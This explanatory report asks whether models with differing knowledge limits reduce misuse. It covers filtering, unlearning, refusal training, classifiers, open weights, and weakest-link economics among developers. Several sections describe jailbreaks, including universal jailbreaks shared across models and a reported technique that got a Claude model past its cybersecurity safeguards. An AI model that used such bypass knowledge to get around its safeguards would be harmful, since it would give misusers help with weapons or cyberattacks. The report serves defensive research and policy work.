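# Whether a diversity of AI models with different knowledge limits reduces misuse

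## What AI models withhold, and how their limits differ

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous amounts of text. Some of that text, such as virology papers, descriptions of the chemistry of poisons, and accounts of how intruders broke into computer networks, could help a person do serious harm. Developers therefore put knowledge limits on their models to hinder misusers, people or groups who try to get AI help for serious harm. A knowledge limit is anything that keeps a model from giving out hazardous knowledge, whether the model never learned it or learned it but doesn't release it. These limits also hinder students, doctors and security engineers, who need much of the same knowledge.

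Developers set these limits largely on their own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with more than 100 expert contributors, found that developers apply different safeguards and vary widely in their approaches to technical risk. Anyone with an internet connection can therefore choose among many capable models with different limits. Researchers disagree about whether these differences protect the public or undermine each developer's safeguards.

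### How developers limit what a model gives out

In data filtering, a developer removes hazardous material from the training data before training begins, so that the model never learns it. How completely the knowledge is absent depends on the filter. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that most leading laboratories do some basic filtering, and that unwanted passages often sit inside otherwise harmless documents, so discarding whole documents also removes good material. Bengio and colleagues add that filtering seems to work better against a broad field of knowledge than against a narrow behaviour. Developers choose which field to filter. Moonshot, a Chinese company, removed cyber-related data from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro but kept general coding skill, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. *DETER* (2026),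 a study of resistance to tampering, reports that filtering withstands retraining better than later attempts to remove the knowledge.

Unlearning begins after a model has learned hazardous material. The developer trains the model further to remove its knowledge of one field while leaving the rest intact. An influential early demonstration was the Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which uses 4,157 multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The Center's method reduced a model's score on those questions to the level of random guessing and barely changed its score on a general knowledge test. Its researchers concluded that the knowledge was gone, since even jailbreaks (ways of asking that get past safeguards) failed to draw it out. Later work has undermined that conclusion. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct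 Language Functions* (2026) cites several studies in which targeted retraining often recovered the knowledge, and in which much of the information may have stayed in the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its answers. Some of the knowledge therefore often remains after unlearning, even when the model scores poorly on a test of it.

Trained refusal leaves all of the model's knowledge in place. Developers fine-tune the model (train it further on new data) to decline harmful requests, and they write their own jailbreaks and train the model to resist them. A request phrased in a way that this training did not cover may still draw out the knowledge. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse*, an overview from the time of GPT-4, reports that users jailbroke that model within 24 hours of its release, although OpenAI had spent six months on safety measures. Current models resist most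 of the older jailbreaks, but new ones keep appearing, and developers can only train against failures they have examples of.

Input and output filters are smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that work outside the model. They read the user's request, the model's answer or both, and step in when they detect hazardous content. The model itself keeps all its knowledge. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes one such classifier. It blocks requests that are clearly harmful, requests that could help make either a cure or a weapon, and, as a safety margin, some requests that are very probably innocent. A less capable model answers the blocked requests instead. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, the margin was so wide that the classifier caught almost every biology question. A revision in August 2026 cut the number of times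 users were switched to the weaker model by about 85%, though virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked. Developers can also watch for suspicious patterns across many requests and close the accounts behind them.

Finally, a developer can set different limits for different users. It checks each user's identity and intended use, and gives those who pass a version with fewer safeguards, so they can reach knowledge that remains in the model. The Center for AI Safety proposed this kind of arrangement in 2024, with an unlearned model for the public and the unrestricted one for approved security professionals and virologists.

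Most developers combine several of these methods because one may work where another fails. A model that lacks a piece of knowledge and one that merely withholds it can seem equally strict to users, but the difference becomes apparent once someone other than the developer controls the weights.

### Closed and open-weight models

The weights of a closed model stay on computers that the developer controls or has contracted for. Users send their requests through an app or a programming interface, so the developer can log requests, tighten a filter quickly or ban a customer. Some closed services let customers fine-tune a model within limits the developer sets.

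An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Researchers can study it, hospitals or firms can use it without sending private data elsewhere, and people with little money can adapt it to languages that the large companies neglect. But the release is irreversible. As Bengio and colleagues explain, a hosting site can take a model down, which deters casual misusers, but anyone who saved a copy can keep using it or post it somewhere else. The developer can't monitor requests, because the model runs on the user's own machine. If the developer publishes a corrected version, nobody has to install it.

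When anyone can copy a model's weights, filters outside the model are the easiest limits to remove. Clifford noted that a user can often switch them off by changing a few lines of code. Vetting users doesn't work either, because anyone can get the file. Trained refusal is part of the weights, but so is the knowledge it withholds, and a user can remove the refusal by fine-tuning. Filtering the training data leaves less knowledge to recover, although a determined user can try to teach the model the missing material.

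Someone could also steal a closed model's weights, which would give them the full model without the developer's filters and monitoring. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025, but they judged that current security may be insufficient against sophisticated thieves.

### One model under two sets of limits

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share the same underlying model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos through two verification programmes.

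Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable's classifiers block penetration testing (staged attacks on a computer system to find its weak points), the writing of code that exploits a software flaw, and most biology research. An older Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, answers the blocked cybersecurity requests, and Opus 5 answers the biology ones. The classifiers hold back considerable capability, since Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 already published software vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own test. Business customers outside the verification programme can still use Mythos 5.2 through a separate product that scans their code for vulnerabilities.

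Anthropic introduced the first such pair in June 2026 and reserved Mythos for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). It has since changed the limits several times. Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 did, and the company says its safeguards are as robust as before. The number of models on the market is therefore a poor guide to the number of different limits, because the same knowledge can be offered under several limits at once, and a closed model's limits can change from one month to the next.

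### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with a model than without it. Researchers measure it by giving one group a model and a comparison group something else, usually internet access. Suppose novices with a search engine complete 20% of the steps in a laboratory procedure correctly and novices with a model complete 50%. The model's uplift would be 30 percentage points.

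Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what existing models, the internet and other tools already make possible. If two equally helpful models are already available, a new model with the same 30 points of uplift over a search engine gives misusers almost nothing new. Uplift and marginal risk are easy to confuse. Anthropic, for instance, writes that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant uplift, and explains this as capabilities "they could not find anywhere else", which is a claim about marginal risk.

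In a 2026 case, a report described a technique for getting Fable 5 to do cybersecurity work that its safeguards normally block. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, the company gave the same work to less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. It found that many of them could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of those vulnerabilities. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed nothing unique to its strongest model. The safeguard let through work it was supposed to block, but on this evidence the failure added little risk.

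Bengio and colleagues point out a weakness in this reasoning. Each release may look acceptable because it adds only a little to what earlier ones made possible, while the total increase becomes large. Every model raises the baseline, including those that perhaps should not have been released.

### Three meanings of diversity

Diversity in AI models' limits can mean that the models lack knowledge of different subjects, that their limits on the same subject differ in strength, or that different methods enforce those limits. Five hypothetical models, all closed and equally capable in everything else, illustrate these differences.

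| Model | Virology | Breaking into computer systems | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | Never learned it | Answers freely | Data filtering |
| Birch | Answers freely | Never learned it | Data filtering |
| Cedar | Refuses only blatant requests | Refuses only blatant requests | Trained refusal |
| Dogwood | Refuses nearly everything | Refuses nearly everything | Trained refusal |
| Elm | Blocks nearly everything | Blocks nearly everything | Input and output filters |

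Ash and Birch each lack knowledge of a different subject. Ash can't help a misuser with virology, but Birch can help a lot, so the gap in Ash protects nobody as long as the misuser can use Birch. The gaps could matter for a project that needed both virology and the subject Birch lacks, if the misuser had trouble moving work between the models.

Cedar and Dogwood restrict the same subjects by the same method, but Dogwood is stricter. When Dogwood refuses a question that Cedar answers, the refusal keeps the information only from people who can't or don't use Cedar.

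Dogwood and Elm are about equally strict, but they use different methods, and the difference matters when a limit fails. A universal jailbreak is a way of asking that gets past a model's safeguards on most questions in a hazardous field. One that works on Dogwood may well work on Cedar too, because their developers trained them in the same way, yet fail against Elm's filters. Correlated failure is when several models fail in the same way at the same time, and using models with different methods is the kind of variety most likely to prevent it.

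### The question, and three answers to it

The question is whether, for a fixed number of models, variety in their limits lowers the chance that a misuser succeeds. A fair comparison should also hold the average strength of the limits fixed, since otherwise a varied set of models might look safer only because its limits are stricter on average.

Differences between models' limits can make misuse easier or harder, depending on how many models must fail. Suppose each of five models has a 10% chance of giving a misuser the help they want. If the models have identical limits and always fail together, the chance that at least one fails is 10%. If their limits are so different that they fail independently, the chance is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, so a misuser who needs only one model to fail is about four times as likely to succeed. Now suppose each model holds a separate and necessary part of the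 answer, so the misuser needs all five to fail. The chance is still 10% with identical limits, but 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, with independent ones. Real models fall somewhere between these extremes, and nobody knows their true failure rates.

By the same arithmetic, if a misuser needs only one model to fail, adding a sixth model with independent limits raises their chance of success from 41% to about 47%. A sixth that fails exactly when one of the five does leaves it at 41%, and a sixth with no limits raises it to 100%. Adding a model can't lower the chance as long as the other models stay the same and the misuser can ignore the new one.

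One view is that varied limits make misuse harder, because a misuser has to find the right model, get past several kinds of safeguard or piece together an answer from different models. A second view is that the risk for everyone depends on the least restricted model. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) takes this view of cybersecurity, arguing that once capabilities have spread, restricting individual deployments does little to prevent misuse across the system. A third view is that limits inside models matter little, because the main obstacles to serious harm, such as materials and practical skill, lie outside them. Much of the disagreement is about facts, including whether a misuser refused by one model can turn to another, whether partial help from several models adds up, whether limits in open-weight models survive modification, how quickly other models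 catch up with the most capable ones, and whether they adopt similar limits when they do.

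## The case that varied limits make misuse harder

Few authors defend this view as a whole, but work on related questions supplies four arguments that a market of differently limited models might protect the public. This work comes from security experts who worried that everyone ran the same operating system, officials who guarded weapons secrets, a political scientist who studied why weapons programmes fail, and AI researchers who want to give different customers different versions of one model.

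### One flaw that opens every model

If most people use AI models with the same weaknesses, someone who discovers one weakness can exploit it in all of them. Models whose safeguards work differently are less likely to share a weakness, so variety should limit how many models a single discovery exposes.

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) made this argument about Microsoft Windows, which then ran on nearly all personal computers. Worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, had recently attacked millions of Windows computers, and they spread quickly because the next computer they reached was usually running Windows too. Geer and colleagues explained that a spare copy of a system guards against random breakdowns, but that a society needs different kinds of machines to guard against an attack that works on both copies.

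Bengio and colleagues extend this worry to AI. A small number of models, mostly from the United States and China, underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, so a fault in one model can spread to everything built on it, in several sectors at once. They are concerned with service breakdowns rather than misuse. The first edition of their review, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), found little research on predicting or mitigating single points of failure.

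The argument applies to misuse most strongly after somebody publishes a universal jailbreak. If every major model refuses in the same way, anyone who reads about the jailbreak can get dangerous help until every developer has fixed its own model. If the safeguards differ, the jailbreak works on only one or two models, and their developers can fix the flaw or take the models offline for a week while other models stay available.

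Models from different companies may differ less than this requires. According to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), they often share a basic design and much of their training text, and are further trained in similar ways. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) measures how much models share weaknesses by searching for the smallest number of distinct attacks that together break a chosen share of a set of models, then dividing that number by the number of models. For eight models, the score is 1/8 if a single attack breaks them all and 1 if each needs its own. Among small models that read handwritten digits, the set with the most varied designs took the most attacks to break.

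Language models shared more weaknesses after training on the same model's outputs, a process called distillation. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that breaking all eight models in a set from five developers took 5.4 distinct attacks on average. After all eight had trained on outputs of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, the average fell to 4.1, and after further training on outputs of a Claude model it fell to 3.8. In a less varied set of six, it fell from 3.3 to 1.7 over the same two steps. Testing the models one at a time would have missed much of the change. In another set, the number of attacks needed to break every model fell by 15%, while the average model became only about 5% easier to break. The experiments used full access to the models' weights, which outsiders don't have for closed models, and requests from a general test of harmful behaviour. They are good evidence that distillation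 makes models vulnerable to the same attacks, but weaker evidence about how alike the leading closed models are now.

Those models did not all fail together in July 2026, when Timm, Struppek and colleagues tried 1,500 jailbreaks on four flagship models for the research organisation FAR.AI (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). They found many universal jailbreaks for two of the models and none for the other two. The argument depends on this kind of variety, but the result also shows where the comparison with Windows is weak. A worm does more damage with each machine it infects, so a mixture of machines limits the damage, but a misuser usually needs only one model to fail, and that is more likely when models fail independently.

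Research on algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, supports this case less than its name suggests. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that firms can make worse decisions overall by sharing one algorithm, even if it is the most accurate choice for each firm alone. Their examples are hiring and lending. A common fear in hiring is that a shared algorithm will shut the same applicant out of every job. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that sharing an algorithm raises this risk, and warn against condemning monoculture on a quick analogy with farming. Limits on misuse, by contrast, are meant to shut the same person out everywhere.

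Hedden and Raghavan also note that a single decision-maker can combine several different algorithms into one that often does better than they did separately. Microsoft took a comparable step in 2006, when it announced that Windows Vista would scramble parts of its code to resist worms, according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). An AI developer can likewise put several different safeguards around one model. Variety helps more clearly in this case because a misuser has to get past every layer, whereas across separate models the benefit depends on whether a misuser refused by one can turn to another. However, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports that practical guides recommend stacking safeguards because their mistakes are probably uncorrelated, but that earlier studies of such stacks did not measure whether they are.

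### Parts of a procedure in separate models

A dangerous project draws on many kinds of knowledge. If no single model will supply all of them, a misuser must find out which model can supply each part, extract the parts, and combine them correctly, and could fail at any step. On this reasoning, models with different gaps are safer than models that can each supply the whole procedure.

States have long protected weapons secrets by limiting what each person knows. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project to build the first atomic bombs, wrote in his memoir *Now It Can Be Told* (1962) that each member was to understand "his part in our total effort — that, and nothing more". The Nuclear Museum describes workers who could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, and Groves controlled all travel between sites.

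The arrangement hampered the project's own scientists, which is some evidence that joining separated knowledge is hard. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, sought a compromise between the scientists' wish for free exchange and Groves's rules in a memo included in Alex Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data*. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* describes the compromise as a weekly colloquium open to scientists but closed to technicians. Groves still forbade discussion of production schedules at other sites, although Los Alamos needed them. The same history names two scientists who spied for the Soviet Union from Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall. Both worked where the compartments were loosest, as the argument would predict, though two cases can't establish a pattern.

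Later weapons programmes give the argument more support. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) examined past biological programmes, including those of the United States, the Soviet Union and the Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo, and concluded that gathering the relevant information and expertise did not guarantee success. Success also depended heavily on how a programme organised and managed its people. Covert programmes had a harder time because secrecy limited how much their members could share knowledge with each other.

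However, the comparison fails at an important point. Groves drew the compartments himself, made sure they covered the whole project, and could stop a worker in one from questioning a colleague in another. Nobody assigns gaps to AI models, and one person can question all of them in an afternoon. That person sees every answer, as Groves did, but doesn't have to coordinate a team of specialists. A single model that knows every part would also make the gaps in the others irrelevant.

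Guards and censors did not prevent leaks either. *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (Federation of American Scientists, 2014) summarises the official history, which records more than 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorised people, most of them apparently through carelessness. In 1944 officials still wrongly believed that they had kept foreign spies from learning anything substantial, as Aftergood (2014) recounts in *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*. Groves was wary of harmless-looking publications because, he wrote in the same memoir, intelligence services learn a great deal by piecing together published fragments. Whether dividing knowledge among models would slow a misuser depends on whether the misuser can combine partial help from several of them.

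The compartments argument depends on models having different knowledge gaps, like the hypothetical Ash and Birch, while the shared-flaw argument depends on safeguards that work by different methods, like those of Dogwood and Elm. A market could easily have a lot of one kind of variety and none of the other.

### Knowledge that a developer can switch off

Developers have rarely made versions of one model that differ in what they know, because each version would need its own expensive training run. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposed giving verified users access by category of knowledge. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested a training method that could produce such versions cheaply. The company AE Studio ran this research with Anthropic.

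The method, called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a small module of extra neurons to every layer of a language model for each dual-use subject, meaning one with both good and harmful uses. The model learns by predicting the next piece of a text and adjusting its weights to reduce its errors. General text trains the general-purpose weights. When the text is about virology, the model predicts using both its general weights and its virology module. Training then always adjusts the virology module but adjusts the general weights only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment), so most of the virology knowledge collects in the module.

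Training also switches on a randomly chosen module for some of the general text, so that the rest of the model learns to work with or without it. After training, the developer can delete the virology module from the public version and keep it in a version for a vetted laboratory. With four modules, each kept or deleted, one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 versions.

Roland and colleagues scored a version on a subject by how much training an ordinary model needed to predict that subject's text equally well. A score of 1 matches the ordinary model at the end of its training, and 0.5 matches it at the halfway point. In a first test on children's stories, GRAM averaged 0.95 on the removable topics it kept, against 0.96 for separate models trained on filtered data. On one topic that was switched off, GRAM scored 0.61, and the models trained without that topic scored 0.65. Both scores are well above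 zero because a model can predict much of a story about deadlines without having trained on one.

The more realistic test used a model with 800 million parameters and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module removed the subject about as well as filtering it out of the training data, with little effect on general ability. The researchers then tried to restore the lost knowledge by fine-tuning the model on about half a million tokens (fragments of words) from that subject. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering, while an unlearning method applied after training lost most of its effect. GRAM did better than filtering when the researchers removed the subject labels from half of the training text: removed subjects scored 0.60 under GRAM and 0.85 under filtering, where lower is better. This may be the most useful result, because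 no developer can label its training text perfectly.

Roland and colleagues also trained models of seven sizes, up to five billion parameters. The gap between kept and removed subjects, measured relative to an ordinary model of the same size, widened as the models grew. However, Roland and colleagues note that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones.

The other limits are considerable. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the results as preliminary. The company has not used GRAM in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will. The researchers don't know how well the separation would hold up under the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They also measured how well models predict text, which is only a proxy for how much the models could help a person. Fine-tuning with much more data would probably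 recover part of the knowledge, as it does with filtered models. Some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with ordinary science for any method to separate. A model without its virology module can still read a virology paper that a user pastes into the conversation.

GRAM gives the compartments argument a workable design only if access to each version is restricted. If the public could choose among versions with different gaps, anyone could use one version to get what another lacks. The design makes more sense when a developer ties each vetted customer to one version, so that a virology laboratory gets virology but not cybersecurity. A dishonest employee or a stolen account would then give access to one subject instead of all of them, which is close to what Groves wanted.

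### The model at hand

Some would-be misusers ask whatever model is already on their phone and give up when it refuses. Each limited model therefore stops a few people, even when a laxer model is easy to find.

Timm and colleagues cite cases in which people acting alone used models to plan mass shootings and bombings. These cases don't show how many others gave up after a model refused, because those people left little trace. Small obstacles plausibly matter, as Bengio and colleagues judged in the case of hosting sites that take a model down.

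On its own terms, the argument supports having limits more than varying them. Suppose 100 misusers are split evenly between two models and never try the other one. Fifty fail whether each model stops half of its misusers or one stops 90% and the other 10%. Variety helps in this example only when the stricter limits are on the more popular model. With 80 people on the strict model and 20 on the lax one, 74 fail. The *International AI Safety Report* found in 2025 that a few companies held most of the market, so the limits on their models would matter much more than the average across all models.

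Misusers refused by one model can also try another. The cost of finding a universal jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold among the models that Timm and colleagues tested, and they warn that terrorists stopped by one model could look for another that will help. They collected many of their jailbreaks from published work, forums and social media, where a casual misuser could find them too. How many refused misusers try a second model is an empirical question, but if most do, the lax model in the example ends up serving nearly everyone.

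### Time to prepare

Even if knowledge limits eventually fail, they are worth having because they delay misuse. A dangerous ability appears first in a few models, and defenders can use the time before it spreads to repair software, improve detection or stockpile medicines. Anthropic's decision to give Mythos to cyberdefenders first fits this reasoning, since defenders could look for flaws before attackers had the same tool.

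A delay is more useful when defenders can prepare quickly. If other models catch up in nine months, a company that needs three months to repair its software has time to finish, while a health service that needs five years to develop and stockpile a treatment can complete little of the work. Delay is therefore probably more useful in cybersecurity than in biology, provided that defenders know about the danger and use the time.

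The available time may be short. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (November 2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. The lag could differ in a particular hazardous field, especially if developers filter that field out of their open models.

Variety in limits can also shorten the delay, which ends when the first comparable model with loose limits appears. A mixture of strict and loose models delays misuse only if the most capable models have the strict limits. That depends on how quickly other models catch up and whether their developers then adopt similar limits.

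## The case that the least restricted model sets the risk

A misuser chooses which model to ask. If one model refuses and another of similar ability helps, the refusal delays the misuser by only a few minutes. On this view, the danger depends on the most useful help available anywhere, and the average strictness of models hardly matters.

Suppose each model has a score from 0 to 100 for how much it would help a misuser in one field, given its ability and its limits. A very capable model with strict limits might score 5, and a less capable one with no limits might score 40. The misuser chooses the model with the highest score. Adding another model that scores 5 leaves the highest score at 40, but adding a permissive one that scores 60 raises it to 60.

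For a fixed average score, a varied set of models is riskier than a uniform one, at least if a misuser can find the highest-scoring model and needs no other. If five models each score 20, the misuser can do no better than 20. If four score 5 and one scores 80, the average is still 20, but the misuser can use the model that scores 80. The highest score is always above the average unless all the scores are the same.

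FAR.AI's announcement of its jailbreak tests, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), has the subtitle "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model". The text limits this claim to models that misusers can reach and that are among the most capable. FAR.AI also describes the search for such a model as a race, because a refused misuser may give up, or attract the attention of security staff, before finding one that helps. The more often that happens, the more the highest score of any model overstates the danger.

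The number of developers matters too. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that as training becomes cheaper, more organisations will build capable models and make more varied decisions about safeguards. It cites an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020. Two years later, Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Some developers leave safeguards out on purpose because safeguards can make a product worse. Mistral released some models without them so that users could test and refine their own moderation. If each developer of a highly capable model independently had a one in 20 chance of releasing it without safeguards, the chance of at least one such release would be about 23% with five developers and 79% with 30.

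### Why strict limits gain a developer little

Economists have a name for protection that is only as good as its worst part: they call it weakest-link protection. A city wall is an example if invaders can choose to climb it at its lowest point. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, worked out how much effort each party will put into such a defence. Party *i* gains a value *v* if the defence holds and pays a cost *c* for each unit of its own effort *x*. The probability *P* that the defence holds depends on the smaller of the two efforts:

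payoff to *i* = *P*(min(*x*₁, *x*₂)) × *vᵢ* − *cᵢxᵢ*

Two developers with equally capable models are in this position if misusers always go to the laxer one. In this example, which uses invented numbers, avoiding a serious incident is worth $100 million a year to each developer. The chance of avoiding one is 80% if the laxer developer has no limits, 95% if its limits are moderate and 99% if they are strict. Moderate limits cost developer A $2 million a year, and strict ones $4 million. The table gives A's expected payoff in millions of dollars.

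| A's limits | Rival has none | Rival has moderate limits | Rival has strict limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Moderate | 78 | 93 | 93 |
| Strict | 76 | 91 | 95 |

If the rival has no limits, A's strict ones cost $4 million and prevent nothing. A always does best by matching its rival, so a strict rival gives A a reason to be strict too. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found some support for this effect. Participants in their experiments free rode least when the smallest contribution set the result, and most when only the largest one counted. AI companies may find it harder to cooperate than the participants did, since they compete for customers and can't easily inspect each other's safeguards.

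Suppose the rival, B, pays $10 million for each step up, perhaps because it has fewer customers to share the cost. With A at least as strict, moderate limits are worth $85 million to B and strict ones $79 million, so B stops at moderate. A would have gone further but stops there too. Varian's general result is that the party with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level for everyone. If costs differ, adding parties tends to lower the level, because any newcomer may be more reluctant than all the others. The harm in this model comes from the differences between developers, since identical parties settle on the level that is best for them as a group, however many there are.

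Varian's model also leaves out harm to the public. If an incident would cost other people $1 billion, moving both developers from moderate to strict limits would save the public an average of $40 million a year and cost the developers $12 million, but B still wouldn't adopt strict limits voluntarily.

Anthropic has rewritten its safety policy on similar reasoning. It had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. The version in force since February, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), explains that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", though it adds that this has not happened yet. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless from recommendations for the whole industry that it can't commit to following alone. The first group includes keeping its protections against chemical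 and biological weapons at least as robust as they are now. Anthropic also promises that if it has strong evidence that all its competitors with the most capable models have contained catastrophic risk, it will match or exceed them, and delay its own models until it can. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit in London, judged in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that admitting such constraints is better than keeping commitments the company wouldn't honour, but that whether the change does good depends partly on how other companies react.

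### How small additions become a large one

A developer that can't lower the total risk can still ask whether its own release would raise it. The answer depends on the baseline. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes a fixed historical standard from whatever is available at the time in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* notes that developers are inconsistent about which one they use.

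The choice of baseline can matter a great deal. Suppose the most helpful model available to misusers scores 40, and every developer is willing to release a model that scores up to 3 points above the best one already available. If each release adds the full 3 points, the tenth model scores 70, which is 30 points above the starting level, even though each developer truthfully reported that its model added little. If each model had been compared with the original 40 instead, every release after the first would have failed the same test.

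*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, openly or by implication, to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework allows the company to loosen its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first conclude that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. The last condition slows the weakening of safeguards but doesn't stop it, because a company that only has to be more protective than the least careful developer can loosen its safeguards whenever that developer does.

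Under Meta's framework, a model reaches the critical threshold if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without it. Taken literally, that test could clear two equally dangerous models, because if either were removed, the scenario would still be possible with the other. Courts have faced this problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine could argue that its carelessness made no difference, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every mine liable.

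Withdrawing a dangerous closed model lowers the baseline again, but an open-weight release is permanent. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore calls it a "slippery slope" to judge each open release against earlier ones. The policy organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open models, also address the problem in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The framework keeps marginal risk as one test for release, but advises developers to review periodically whether the accumulated rise in risk calls for a different threshold. It also advises them to measure the most help a skilled team could get from the model after modifying it, rather than the help it gives as released.

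The online essay *marginal risk is bs* makes a blunter objection. It describes a laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and argues that a second, equally careless laboratory would be no excuse. This is persuasive about responsibility, but the comparison is an imperfect guide to misuse. A second laboratory nearly doubles the monthly risk, while a second, equally permissive model may add little if every misuser would have found the first anyway.

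### What the argument assumes about misusers

Williams and colleagues examined when a company could loosen its restrictions to match a laxer rival without increasing misuse. First, misusers must know that the rival's model will help them. Second, they must be able to switch to it easily, which is less likely if it is an open-weight model that they have to run themselves. Third, the two permissive models together must be no more useful to them than one. Williams and colleagues think the third condition is unlikely to hold and call the first two questionable, although they think switching is probably easy in most cases.

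A company must also judge its rival correctly. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections before it had established whether the model needed them. If a developer can't be sure about its own model, it will be less sure about a competitor's model, whose safeguards it may never see in full. Competition also gives it a reason to believe those safeguards are weak.

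The weakest-link argument applies better to persistent, well-informed misusers than to casual ones. A developer that loosens a popular model because a laxer one exists may give real help to misusers who had never heard of the laxer model. The argument is a stronger reason to tighten the least restricted models than to loosen the most restricted ones.

### A common minimum

If the least restricted capable model sets the risk, a small improvement to its safeguards does more good than a large improvement to those of a model that already refuses nearly everything. The obvious policy is to require every model above some level of ability to meet a minimum standard.

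The most concrete proposal is the FAR.AI Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which Timm and colleagues published in July 2026 with their test results. It asks developers to use reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered jailbreak of certain common kinds can reliably get usable help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, or with cyberattacks. The first version covers 67 basic techniques and combinations of them. It leaves out more powerful but more expensive methods that adapt to a particular model by trial and error, so a model that meets the standard may still be insecure. A model that fails it is vulnerable to methods that competitors already resist.

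Timm and colleagues base their standard on what some companies have already achieved, so meeting it requires no new science. They recommend several layers of defence, including monitors that read the model's reasoning before it answers and filters that screen the whole conversation instead of each message alone. FAR.AI suggests that governments could make the standard a condition of public contracts and use it as a reference point in international talks.

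Varian's analysis suggests how a minimum could work in law. A court or regulator sets a level of care. After an incident, a developer that met the level owes nothing, and one that fell short pays for everyone else's losses. If strict limits were the required level in the example above, Developer B would save $10 million a year by staying at moderate limits but would face an expected bill of $55 million, which is 5% of the $1.1 billion that an incident would cost A and the public. Under this rule, B would choose strict limits. Enforcing it would require tracing the incident to a model, which is difficult if the misuser ran the model privately.

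GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* proposes a minimum standard for safeguards that would rise as models become more helpful to misusers. Companies would report how well their safeguards perform on shared tests and how often they block innocent questions, with separate results for each version they offer, including pairs such as Fable and Mythos. GovAI also wants special access for vetted scientists, because a strict minimum might otherwise shut them out of every capable model.

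### Objections to a common minimum

If every developer meets the minimum with the same kind of filter, one jailbreak could defeat them all. FAR.AI's standard lists attacks to resist but doesn't specify how, so developers could meet it in different ways. However, the cheapest way is to copy the companies that already pass. Shared weaknesses give a misuser who needs only one model fewer chances of success, but they also make each discovery more valuable, which may encourage people to search harder.

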